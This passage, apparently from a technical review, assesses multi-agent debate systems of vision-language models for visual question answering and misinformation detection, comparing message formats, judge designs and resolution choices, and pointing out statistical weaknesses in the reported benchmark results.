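| One or two sentences of relevant visual evidence | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| The vision model's hidden states | 81.0 | 65.4 |

On CLEVR, accuracy was 22.7 points lower with words than with hidden states. But the vision model's replies averaged only about one word, so this barely tested what language can convey. Asking for a sentence or two of relevant evidence recovered about half of the loss. On GQA, the gap was only 3.6 points, which is within the variation between training runs, and asking for evidence lowered accuracy. The two models have only 256 and 500 million parameters, so the loss would probably be smaller with a stronger model describing the image.

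In the top row of the table, a small model that never saw the pictures answered 46.2% of the GQA questions correctly after training, because many questions have a likely answer. Tests that are partly solvable by guessing make words look like a better substitute for pictures than they are.

### Sending parts of the picture as well as words

Even when every agent can see the image, the format of the messages affects accuracy. *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared several formats in a debate of at most five rounds, using the affirmative, negative and judge roles of Liang and colleagues. All three agents were instances of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They exchanged ordinary text, a graph (a structured list of objects or events and the relations between them), or extracts from the original input. An extract is a cropped region of a photograph that an agent considers relevant, or a short segment or clip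 of sound or video.

These preliminary experiments used GQA for photographs, DCASE for sound recordings and NextQA for video. Accuracy is in percent:

| Agents exchange | Photographs | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.9 | 47.6 | 72.4 |
| Graph | 60.6 | 44.4 | 74.2 |
| Extracts | 71.2 | 48.7 | 75.2 |
| Text and graph | 70.8 | 48.0 | 74.4 |
| Text and extracts | 77.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 |
| Graph and extracts | 76.4 | 48.9 | 74.4 |
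| All three | 77.5 | 49.8 | 77.2 |

Replacing text with extracts improved results by only 1.1 to 2.8 points, while adding extracts to text improved them by 8.7 points for photographs, 3.3 for sound and 4.0 for video. An agent that receives an image region without an explanation has to work out why the region matters, and if it receives only the explanation, it has to find the evidence itself. The graph, which is still a description in words, did worse than text on photographs and sound, and slightly better on video.

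Adding visual extracts to a debate does not always use more tokens. On GQA, a debate with text and image regions used 6,060 tokens per question, compared with 6,615 for text alone, because agents wrote shorter descriptions and needed fewer rounds. Video uses many more, and adding clips raised the total from about 40,000 tokens to 90,000.

A cropped region adds no information to the full photograph, unless the model shrinks large images before reading them. The gain therefore fits the argument that sharing an image does not limit what debate can achieve, and that agents in such debates fail because they overlook or misread details. When Fan and colleagues sent only the coordinates of a region, accuracy dropped substantially, so telling an agent where to look was evidently not enough.

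The text-only debates also made more unsupported statements. Fan and colleagues measured this with FaithScore, which checks how well the input supports the claims in an answer. On GQA, the score was 0.61 with text, 0.64 with regions and 0.71 with both. FaithScore also penalises correct inferences from common sense, so a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

All seven formats are forms of debate, so the comparison shows how agents should communicate in a debate but not whether debate is worth using. A single model given the same cropped regions might do as well.

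### From answering questions to labelling posts

These tests consist of questions about pictures, sounds and videos, while misinformation classification involves checking whether a photograph and a caption belong together. Showing the evidence should help there too, but the size of the benefit may differ for three reasons.

Unlike "What colour is the car beside the tree?", the question "Is this post misleading?" doesn't specify which part of the image to examine, so agents may crop a shop sign and ignore people's sleeves. The caption gives some guidance, since an agent can check its place, date and event one by one, but a system that sends image regions can still send only what an agent has noticed.

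Losing a detail also reduces accuracy less when there are only two labels. In the flood example, losing the detail in ten more posts out of 100 produces five more errors, because a guess is right half the time. On open questions, it could produce nearly ten, because guesses are rarely right. A small difference in classification accuracy can therefore reflect a larger difference in how much evidence is lost before the verdict. Recall on misleading posts may show that difference more clearly.

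Finally, some mismatches are not in any one region of the photograph. The style of the buildings, the vegetation and the light may together suggest the wrong country. In such cases, sending the whole photograph again might help more than sending a crop. The tests of MAD-Sherlock on NewsCLIPpings and VERITE did not vary the format of the messages, so they do not show which format works best.

### When models attend more to text

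One possible reason why agents overlook details is text dominance, the tendency of models that take several kinds of input to rely too heavily on the text. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured it through attention, the weights that a model gives to the tokens it has read when it generates the next one. They defined two indices:

- The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the average attention per text token divided by the average attention per non-text token. Values above 1 mean that a text token gets more attention.
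- The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) is the text's share of all attention divided by its share of all tokens.

Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and 900 image tokens, and each group receives half of the attention. The MDI is (0.5/100) / (0.5/900), or 9. The AEI is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The MDI can therefore be high even when the image as a whole receives much of the attention.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, the MDI of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 33.1 in the last two, although image tokens still received 54.4% of the attention there. For video the MDI was far higher, reaching 157.5 in the last layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B.

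Redundancy may explain part of the imbalance. An image or video takes up many tokens that largely repeat one another, so each gets little attention. Repeating the same sound tokens ten times raised an audio model's MDI from 1.2 to 8.7. A graph model, whose tokens are few and dense, was the exception. It gave more attention to each graph token than to each text token, until repeating the graph tokens ten times reversed the balance.

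Wu and colleagues tested whether models ignore images only when the images don't matter, which would make uneven attention harmless. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five groups by the MDI of LLaVA-1.5-7B and removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest MDI and fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest. The model gave each image token the least relative attention on the questions where it most needed the image. The reported accuracies are all multiples of five, which suggests that the groups were small, perhaps only 20 questions each.

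Attention also does not reliably show what determines an answer, as the paper acknowledges. In another test, the authors kept only the most informative 10% of the image tokens. The MDI in the last layers fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 33.7%. If the imbalance itself caused many errors, accuracy should have improved more, although removing tokens may also have discarded useful detail.

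Debate could make the problem worse because each round adds text. If a 900-token transcript were added to the prompt with 100 text tokens and 900 image tokens, and each text token still got nine times as much attention as an image token, the image's share of attention would fall from 50% to 9%. Real models may adjust, and Wu and colleagues did not study debates, so this calculation is a reason to measure the effect, not a prediction of it.

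### When a sign contradicts the scene

A more direct test is to make text and scene disagree and see which one the model follows. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to estimate where a photograph was taken. They prepared 5,111 photographs in five versions: the original, one with selected signs blanked out, and three with new text on the signs. The new text either suited the location, was unrelated to it, or named a place on another continent.

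With the conflicting signs, the median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Where the researchers could locate the place named on the false sign, 6.5% to 20.1% of estimates, depending on the model, were within 50 kilometres of it. Some of the added error came from disruption rather than from following the sign, since unrelated text also raised the average error, by 959 kilometres compared with blank signs. Conflicting text raised it by 1,577.

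Following a sign is often sensible. All 20 models did better with the original signs than with blank ones, and nobody had told them that some signs were false. A more relevant test for misinformation is therefore whether a model notices the conflict when asked to compare the text with the scene. When Li and colleagues tested two models this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the AIM debates, reported a conflict in only 14.2% of the altered photographs, and GPT-4o-mini in 32.8%.

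A prompt that warned of possible conflicts raised the detection rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49.0% but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and estimating locations. The 49.0% is hard to interpret because the measure covers only altered photographs, so a model that always reported a conflict would score 100%. The rates may also differ for out-of-context posts, because a news caption is separate from the photograph, whereas these signs were inside it. Still, the rates show that a model can take in both kinds of evidence without detecting that they conflict.

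### Evidence that the bias can reverse

Other work casts doubt on a general preference for text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Each passage came either as ordinary text or as an image of the same text. The researchers recorded how often a model consistently followed the passage in each form and calculated

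G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate).

A model that follows both forms equally often has a G of 0. One that follows only the image has +100, and one that follows only the text has −100. In a second experiment, each prompt contained two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as text and one as an image. These are results for five of the models on one of the two question sets, ConflictQA:

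| Model | One passage, either form | Two passages, image first | Two passages, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.1 | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | +58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image throughout, and LLaVA favoured the text. Qwen and InternVL mostly followed whichever passage came last. The preference reversed when the order of the passages did for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and for six on the other question set, NQ-Swap. The preferences also depended on the questions. On NQ-Swap, with both passages present, Claude's G was only +4.3 with the image first and +19.4 with the text first.

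The images in this study were pictures of text, so the results concern reading, not recognising clothes or buildings, and they don't show that Claude would trust a photograph over a caption. But they do show that it is too simple to say that models prefer text. LLaVA models favoured text unusually strongly in this study. The evidence that attention to images is lowest where images matter most also came from LLaVA models, and MAD-Sherlock used an earlier LLaVA model for every agent when it compared roles. Those findings may not apply to other model families.

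If a debate prompt puts the photograph before the transcript, a model that gives more weight to the evidence that comes last will rely more on the transcript. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the photograph after the transcript.

### Visual errors in current models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

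The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and four closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning reduced these errors far less than it reduced errors on text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

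Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed on it, so the collection over-represents known weaknesses, and these figures do not estimate how often current models misread ordinary news photographs. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The finding about reasoning is more informative, because it comes from comparing the same models with more and less reasoning.

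Text-centric debate largely adds more reasoning in words. If an agent has mistaken short sleeves for coats, thinking longer about the Chinese winter will not correct the error, but another agent that looks at the photograph afresh might. However, copies of one model are likely to misread the same details, just as they share false beliefs, so using a different model or enlarging part of the image seems more promising than another round of argument.

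### A judge who cannot see the image

However, there is also evidence that words can be enough. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had vision-language models argue about an image before a judge that could read only text. The four debating models had about seven billion parameters each, and the judge was a reasoning model with 32 billion. The questions came from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, and from MMMU and MathVista, which also require subject knowledge and mathematics.

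Two models debated only the questions on which they disagreed, and each defended its own answer. Both also wrote a detailed description of the image. After two rounds, the judge assessed whether each argument was relevant, believable and specific, and whether it fitted the same debater's description. For comparison, the researchers also ran open consultancy, with one model defending its own answer. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions, in percent:

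| Model | Alone | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |

A judge without the image did better than every model that could see it, beating the strongest by 5.5 points. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which limits the judge to the information in the transcript. The debaters had all the information in the image but used it badly, so a judge with less information could still outperform them.

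Debate improves accuracy only on the disputed questions. If Qwen2.5-VL and its opponents disagreed on 30% of questions, for example, a gain of 5.5 points on those would raise overall accuracy by less than two points.

The judge may also have solved some questions itself rather than only weighing the debaters' arguments. It is much larger than the debaters and trained to reason, and on multiple-choice questions it could reject both of their answers. On a mathematics question with a diagram, it may have worked out the solution from the descriptions. Separating this from the effect of debate would require testing the same judge on the two descriptions without the arguments. The paper reports a significant benefit from debate on reasoning tasks such as those in MMMU, where all four models had low accuracy. On MME, the test most like a two-label classification, results got worse when one debater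 was much stronger than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL.

The judge cannot check a description against the image. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, a program marked genuine quotations, but nothing comparable distinguishes a true statement about a photograph from a confident false one. The consistency check catches a debater that contradicts itself but misses one that invents a detail and repeats it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, and they list fake-news detection among the uses that could pose serious risks to society.

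### How much fits into sixty words

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) measures how much is lost when agents describe images in words. A listener that saw no images had to answer a multiple-choice question about a scene. Two to six agents, who knew the question but not the answer options, each saw one view of the scene and sent the listener a message of about 60 words. For comparison, the same model also answered the question while seeing all the views itself.

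The researchers used another model to exclude questions that it could answer without any image. Because the result might depend on which model did this, they repeated the selection with a second one. They tested five models on both selections, and in nine of the ten comparisons, relying on messages lowered the score by less than four points or raised it slightly. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 38.7% to 28.7% when a larger model from its own family had selected the questions. With the other selection, it fell only from 33.7% to 31.5%.

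These small losses are weak evidence that words are nearly as good as pictures, because accuracy was low in both conditions. No model scored above 39% on these questions even with every view, and guessing would give 25% if each question had four options. The models may have lost little without the images because they got little out of them in the first place.

Better evidence comes from testing the agents' best messages. Chaudhuri and Ghosh sampled several sets of messages for each question and kept the set that most helped the listener find the correct answer. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 58.9%, about 20 points more than it did with all the views. This overstates what is achievable in practice, because choosing the best messages required knowing the answer, and some of them may have helped by luck. But it suggests that the agents often chose the wrong 60 words, and that this was a bigger obstacle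 than the length limit.

More conversation did little to help them choose. With a listener that picked the most probable option directly, accuracy was 29.1% after one round of messages with no exchange between the agents, and 28.2% after four rounds of exchange. Letting the agents question one another gave 31.2%, the best result of 27 designs that respected the rules, but these differences are small for a test of 677 questions. Training the agents on whether the listener succeeded worked better, raising accuracy from 28.7% to 34.7% with a listener that reasoned before it answered, without making the messages longer.

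The errors in the messages resemble those that could mislead a judge in a debate about a photograph. In one example, an agent saw a green line and an orange object and wrongly connected the two. A listener who could see the image could have rejected the claim, but the listener in the experiment accepted it and gave the wrong answer. In another, two agents described the same object from different sides, and the listener counted it twice.

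Both studies gave their agents a specific question, and both support the view that words can convey visual evidence when the speaker has been told what the evidence is for. For a news post, the describer should at least be given the caption, so that it looks for signs of winter. It is then doing much of the classification itself, because it decides which details are relevant, and the debate that follows cannot recover the details it left out.

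A procedure from *See2Think* (2026) could show how often words suffice for a given collection of posts. A model that sees an image and a question describes the relevant details without answering. A text-only model then tries to answer five times from the description. *See2Think* discards every question that this model gets right at least three times, because such questions do not require the image itself. With only two labels, this threshold is too low, since a model that guesses would pass half the time. Requiring five correct answers would reduce that to about 3%. The count should also cover only misleading pairs, because a model that calls everything genuine would get every genuine pair right without the image. The remaining pairs would be suitable for testing whether debaters do better when they can show one another the photograph.

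## Debate designs that keep the image in view

Designers have tried several ways to keep visual evidence from getting lost in a debate. Some add an agent whose only job is to compare the picture with the text. Others collect evidence about both before the debate starts, let agents send each other parts of the picture, or change the size at which agents see it.

### An analyst for the relation between image and text

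*MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) decides whether a social media post is sarcastic, hateful or misleading. Four analysts see both the image and the text but have different instructions:

- The surface analyst considers only explicit cues in the words and the picture.
- The deep reasoner looks for implied meanings and hidden intentions.
- The modality contraster checks whether the image and the text agree or contradict each other.
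- The social contextualist draws on cultural and social knowledge.

Each of the four analysts answers yes or no with a brief reason, and none has a fixed side. The debate ends if all four agree. Otherwise, a judge scores the responses for logic, consistency and plausibility, and a reflection agent points out errors. The two analysts with the highest scores then revise their responses, and the judge scores them again. The revisions count only if they raise the average of the two scores by at least 0.1. For example, they count if the scores rise from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.85 and 0.65, because the average rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

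In the next round, the analysts read only the best response so far and, if the revisions passed, the criticism. After at most three rounds, a summary agent gives the label. Lu, Bi and colleagues say the 0.1 rule avoids over 60% of reflection calls. But as they describe it, the system must write and score the revisions before calculating the gain, so the rule can only determine whether the revisions are used.

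For the photograph of the liquor queue, the contraster has a more specific question to answer than "Is this post misleading?", and the question directs it to the conflict between the month and the clothes. To find out how much each analyst contributes, the team removed one at a time. All four analysts ran on the same model, either LLaMA 4 Maverick or Claude 4 Sonnet. Accuracy is in percent:

| Version | LLaMA 4 Maverick | Claude 4 Sonnet |
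|---|---|---|
| All four analysts | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| No surface analyst | 80.4 | 87.6 |
| No deep reasoner | 78.4 | 86.3 |
| No social contextualist | 77.5 | 86.1 |
| No modality contraster | 75.7 | 85.7 |
| One model, no debate | 75.4 | 82.5 |

Removing the contraster lowered accuracy the most with both models. With LLaMA, accuracy fell almost to the level of a single model. With Claude, it stayed 3.2 points above the single model, and removing the contraster was only slightly worse than removing the deep reasoner or the social contextualist.

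The full system's scores in this experiment match its scores on MMSD, the sarcasm test, so the experiment doesn't show how much the contraster helps with misinformation. Sarcasm often pairs cheerful words with a dismal picture, so a role that looks for contrasts should be unusually useful there.

### How much 500 posts can show

Each of the three tests has 500 posts. If a method classifies 80% of such posts correctly, its score on a random 500 will usually fall within 3.5 points of 80%. Comparing two methods on the same posts is more precise, because many posts are easy or hard for both. Suppose that on 100 of the 500 posts, one method is right and the other is wrong. If the methods are equally good, each should be right on about 50 of those 100. A split of 60 to 40, which is a four-point difference in accuracy, would be about the largest that chance usually produces.

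By this standard, LLaMA's 6.4-point loss without the contraster is probably real. The 1.8-point difference between removing the contraster and removing the social contextualist is only nine posts and could easily be chance. Each of the 500 posts counts for 0.2 points, so no single run can produce 82.1% or 75.7%. Averages over several runs could, but the paper does not mention any.

### Uneven results on misinformation

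The misinformation test uses posts from GossipCop, the celebrity news collection on which Liu and colleagues tested TED. The table compares each model alone with MV-Debate when that model plays all four analysts, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, alone → debate | F1, alone → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.6 → 78.3 | 73.9 → 69.2 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 72.4 → 77.6 | 64.2 → 64.7 |
| InternVL3-14B | 72.2 → 74.4 | 68.7 → 62.3 |
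| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8 → 78.1 | 68.2 → 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8 → 71.1 | 63.7 → 65.6 |

Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 to 11.9 points on sarcasm. The gain was likely smaller because a false story about a celebrity can come with a picture that fits it. The analysts cannot search for evidence, so comparing the image with the text gives them little evidence that the story is false.

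For Claude and InternVL, F1 fell although accuracy rose. This can happen when a system flags fewer posts. F1 equals 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors), where TP is the number of true positives, so TP can be calculated from accuracy and F1. If F1 refers to misleading posts, Claude alone found about 166 of them and made 117 errors. In the debate, it made eight or nine fewer errors but found only about 122. It raised some 50 fewer false alarms but missed 44 more misleading posts, which would be a worse result for a fact-checker who wants to see every suspicious post.

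However, the paper's F1 figures are not always consistent. Without the surface analyst, LLaMA's accuracy on sarcasm fell to 80.4% while its F1 supposedly rose from 83.5% to 87.2%. By the same formula, the full system's scores imply that the test contains at most 316 sarcastic posts, and the reduced system's scores imply at least 334, which is impossible because both were tested on the same 500 posts. The fall in Claude's F1 is therefore weak evidence that debate makes Claude miss more misinformation, and a reason to publish the counts of each kind of error.

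### How much the judge contributes

Claude 4 Sonnet judges the debates even when LLaMA plays all four analysts. On sarcasm, LLaMA's analysts with Claude as judge scored 82.1%, while Claude alone scored 82.5%. Some of LLaMA's improvement may therefore come from a better model choosing among its answers. Debates with Claude as the analysts are a cleaner test of the method, and they gained 7.7 points on sarcasm, although GPT-4o and o4-mini still filled the other two control roles.

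Accuracy also depended heavily on which earlier responses the analysts read. When they received every earlier response instead of only the best one, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 70.1% with LLaMA and from 90.2% to 80.4% with Claude. Both systems then did worse than the same model working alone, so filtering the messages mattered more than any of the four roles, including the contraster. This fits Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, in which agents abandoned correct answers after reading everyone else's.

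It is less clear whether the judge sees the image. In the published pseudocode, the judge receives only the analysts' responses, and the summary agent receives only the record of the debate. If the code works the same way, the analysts see the image, but the agents that control the outcome work only from text.

A three-round debate can take about 28 model calls, with nine in each round and one for the summary. Lu, Bi and colleagues did not compare the debate with a vote over the same number of answers from one model. They also did not test a single prompt that asks for all four kinds of analysis, which would show whether the contraster's question is enough without a separate agent to answer it.

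### A written report on conflicts

*MM-StanceDet* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses an agent to compare image and text, but that agent reports before the debate and takes no part in it. The task is to decide whether a post supports, opposes or is neutral towards a target, such as a politician or a company merger. This raises the same problem as judging whether a post is true, because a picture can reverse the apparent meaning of the words.

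The system first retrieves three similar posts with known labels and written explanations. One agent then analyses the text, another the image, and a third the conflicts between them. Three debaters argue for the three possible labels, and an adjudicator decides. All the agents use GPT-4o-mini. In the paper's formulas, the debaters receive the image, but the published prompts for the debaters and the adjudicator contain only the post's text and the written reports. If the program follows the prompts, the debate uses only text, and any image detail missing from the reports is lost.

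The conflict agent at least sees the picture together with the text and the target, so it can look for whatever would contradict the words. The table shows macro F1 in percent for different combinations of analysts, on 327 posts about Donald Trump and 238 about a merger between two health insurers:

| Analysts | Trump | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| Image only | 42.3 | 57.1 |
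| Conflict only | 55.1 | 63.5 |
| Text and image | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| Full system | 70.1 | 71.9 |

The full system beats separate analyses of text and image by 1.2 and 3.6 points. With so few posts, either gain could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't say whether the reduced versions kept the later stages. If they didn't, part of the gain comes from the debate.

Average scores may also hide the benefit. Lu, Zhao and colleagues examined 200 posts from each of their five collections and found that image and text conflicted in only 9% to 15% of them. If a conflict agent corrected a quarter of the labels on that 15% and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would rise by less than four points. Scores for the conflicting posts alone would be far more informative, but the paper does not report them. The system's gains over GPT-4 Vision were not larger where conflicts were more common, although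 the paper links its advantage to them. Macro F1 was 8.6 to 30.2 points higher on posts about company mergers, where conflicts were rarest, and only 3.5 and 7.6 points higher on the two targets from the war in Ukraine, where they were most common.

The system scored highest on six of the 12 targets in the main test, so its advantage is not general. The comparison also lists MV-Debate among the text-only methods, although MV-Debate's analysts normally see the image. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a conflict agent works better before a debate or during it. In the team's own tests, removing the three analysts lowered scores more than removing the debate did.

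### Collecting evidence before the argument

An analyst can notice that a photograph looks wrong for January but needs outside evidence to show that it comes from a summer festival. MAD-Sherlock gets such evidence from a single image search. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that investigates the text and the image separately before a debate begins.

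A language model that also reads images controls the investigation. It can search the web, question the image, and identify people, places and dates. The system treats each sequence of these actions as a branch of a tree. It extends promising branches but also tries neglected ones, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Every branch gets two scores between 0 and 1:

- The utility score, S_T, is higher for longer searches that use varied tools, avoid repetition and make sense as a whole.
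- The confidence score, S_C, expresses how strongly the evidence supports or refutes the claim, according to a language model.

A weighted average of the confidence and utility scores guides the search, which stops early once the product of the two scores passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 would stop the search with a utility of 0.8 (product 0.72) but not with a utility of 0.4 (product 0.36). The system therefore has to keep looking if its confidence is high after one repetitive search.

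A skeptic then tries to refute the claim and a supporter tries to verify it. Unlike the teams in Debate-to-Detect, both can choose any of four labels: real, false text, false image, or both false. Each states its confidence and cites evidence from the investigation. If a debater adds no evidence to what it has already cited, the system multiplies its confidence by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a stated confidence of 90% becomes 45%.

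This discount should stop a debater from winning by repetition. But a debater can avoid it by citing one thing it hasn't mentioned before, even if that thing is irrelevant or its opponent has already mentioned it. The debate can end early when the two debaters agree. A judge then reads the transcript and the evidence. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system combines the labels from the two investigations instead.

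### When a genuine photograph counts as evidence

Many platforms use deepfake detectors, programs that look for traces of digital manipulation in an image. Sagar and colleagues tested whether a detector's output helps the debate. They used MMFakeBench and DGM4, a collection with many altered faces:

| System | MMFakeBench, accuracy | MMFakeBench, F1 | DGM4, accuracy | DGM4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
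| Best of five detectors alone, by F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Evidence and debate | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Evidence, debate and a detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Adding the detector made the system worse on both collections. On MMFakeBench, it missed more false posts and also flagged more true ones.

The detector checks whether the image has been altered, but the judge has to decide whether the post is false. The photograph of the liquor queue is unaltered, so a good detector will correctly classify it as real. The supporter can then cite this as evidence for the post, although the falsehood is in the caption. Suppose half of all posts are false, but only a fifth of the false ones contain an altered image. When a perfect detector finds no alteration, the probability that the post is false drops only from 50% to 44%. A judge that treats the result as strong evidence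 will make more mistakes than one that never sees it.

Real detectors also miss alterations. In one example, somebody had swapped a face in a photograph so smoothly that the detector confidently labelled the image real, and the system stopped examining it early. Both debaters cited the detector's result along with accurate text sources, and the judge labelled the post real. As in the experiments of Becker and colleagues, the false information reached every agent, so none objected, even though one had the role of skeptic.

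The system might avoid this failure by telling the agents that the detector's result does not cover the caption, or by showing them the result only when the detector reports a manipulation. Sagar and colleagues tested neither option. Their conclusion that detectors should be optional hints fits their results, but they tested only one way of presenting the hint.

Sagar and colleagues did not test the debate this way. They never ran the system with the same evidence and no debate, even though it already has a rule for combining the two investigations' labels without debate. They also did not compare the system with a plain vision-language model. The 0.81 on MMFakeBench therefore reflects the search, the debate and the underlying model together, and the search alone might account for most of it.

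### Choosing what agents send one another

In the AIM experiments, adding image regions to the text debaters used to share evidence helped on average, but the best format varied with the question. Text with regions suited questions about objects and their attributes, while a graph with regions suited counting and spatial relations. Fan and colleagues therefore built a router that chooses a format for each question before the debate.

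First, a single agent answers the question. It also states its confidence, criticises its own answer, says what evidence is missing and marks regions that might help. From this, the router estimates two quantities for each of the seven combinations of text, graph and regions: the probability that a debate will give the right answer, and the number of tokens it will use. It then chooses in three steps:

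1. It drops every combination whose estimated probability of success is below a threshold. If none is left, it takes the one with the highest probability.
2. It drops a combination if adding another format would raise the probability by more than a set margin.
3. It picks the cheapest of those that remain.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the margin is 0.1. The estimated probability is 0.62 for text alone (6,000 tokens), 0.78 for text with regions (6,500 tokens), and 0.80 for text with regions and the graph (7,800 tokens). Text alone passes the threshold, but adding regions would raise the probability by 0.16, which is more than the margin. Adding the graph as well would raise it by only another 0.02, so the router chooses text with regions.

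The router had the highest accuracy on all eight test sets, which covered pictures, sound and video. It beat the most accurate fixed format on each set by up to 4.2 points and used up to 53.4% fewer tokens. Compared with sending everything, it used 14.1% to 54.3% fewer tokens, with the largest savings on video, where clips take many tokens. On GQA, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.1%, but the router used slightly more tokens than text with regions (6,334 against 6,060).

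Training the router takes a lot of computation, because each training question needs seven complete debates. The version for pictures used 500 training questions, so it required 3,500 debates. After that, the router worked on new test sets without further training.

It is uncertain how well this would transfer to misinformation. A simpler router that used only the question type came within 1.2 points of the full router on average. In fact-checking, the question is always whether the post is misleading, so its type would tell the router nothing unless the system first split the caption into separate claims. The router also relies on the first agent to report what is missing, and an agent that has not noticed the sleeves may report full confidence and no missing evidence.

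### Choosing the size of the picture

Vision-language models can process an image at different resolutions. A small version may blur the writing on a shop sign, while a large one uses more tokens and can make the relevant detail harder to find. *DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) sets the resolution separately for each question.

Before the debate, each agent sees the image at a different size and answers alone. The system measures uncertainty by the average negative log-probability of the words in an answer, −(1/n) Σ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave word t and n is the number of words. A model that gives every word a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105, and one that gives 0.7 scores 0.357. An agent counts as confident if its score is at least one standard deviation below the group's mean.

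One test question asks whether a photograph shows the Ringkirche, a church. The agents scored 0.236 with the image at half size, 0.258 at normal size and 0.106 at double size. A score counts as confident if it is at least one standard deviation (0.067) below the mean (0.200), which here means 0.133 or lower. Only the double-size score qualified, so the system gave every agent the double-size image, and they answered correctly. In an ordinary debate at normal size, the agents described pink flowers and a bumblebee that were not in the picture.

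If no agent is confident, all of them receive the image at several sizes. Other rules apply when two or more agents are confident, but with three agents the published threshold makes this almost impossible. For two scores to be a full standard deviation below the mean, the third would have to be two above it, and scores that far apart would have a larger standard deviation. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that 64% of questions on one mathematics test fell under the rule for confident agents who disagree. The program must differ from the published description, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

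DREAM also guards against peer pressure. If an agent is clearly less certain in the last round than it was earlier, the system restores its most confident earlier answer before the judge decides. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of picture questions, in percent:

| Model | One direct answer | Plain debate | Debate with chosen resolution | Full DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.5 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
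| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 47.0 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

Choosing the resolution added only 0.7 to 1.3 points to plain debate. For two of the three models, restoring earlier answers added more. In a related test, giving every agent the half-size image throughout worked about as well as the double-size one (49.7% against 49.5%). Resolution evidently mattered little for the average question, although it may determine the answer to the few that depend on a small detail.

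The rule for restoring answers compares the rise in an agent's uncertainty with how much that uncertainty varied during the debate, so a tiny rise can trigger it if the earlier changes were also tiny. Qwen reached 50.2% accuracy with the trigger set at half a standard deviation, but only 43.3% at a quarter and 45.3% at a full standard deviation, both below plain debate. The authors tried these values on the same tests they used for the main results, so the reported gain is probably somewhat optimistic.

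With Qwen, DREAM used 12.2 million prompt tokens, about 30% more than the 9.4 million used by plain debate. It also needs the probabilities of the generated words, which some commercial models do not provide. It was not tested on captions that misrepresent a photograph. For such posts, it could be useful to combine several sizes, with a large one for the sleeves and a small one for the general season and setting.

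### Opposed arguments as training material

The systems described so far use the debate to reach a verdict directly. TED instead feeds the debate to a trained classifier. Lin and colleagues used a similar design for memes in 2024. They had language models argue that a meme was harmless and that it was harmful, then trained a small language model on labelled memes to judge between the two rationales. Lu, Bi and colleagues cite this design as a way to make such decisions explainable.

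A trained classifier can learn from labels when a persuasive argument is unreliable, which addresses a weakness of prompted judges. But training also makes it harder to tell how much the opposing arguments contribute. In TED, the training mattered more than the debate. For memes, one could test the contribution of the opposing arguments by training the same classifier on a neutral description of equal length. If the classifier did as well with the description, the arguments would be serving mainly as a detailed caption.

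### Separate checks without opponents

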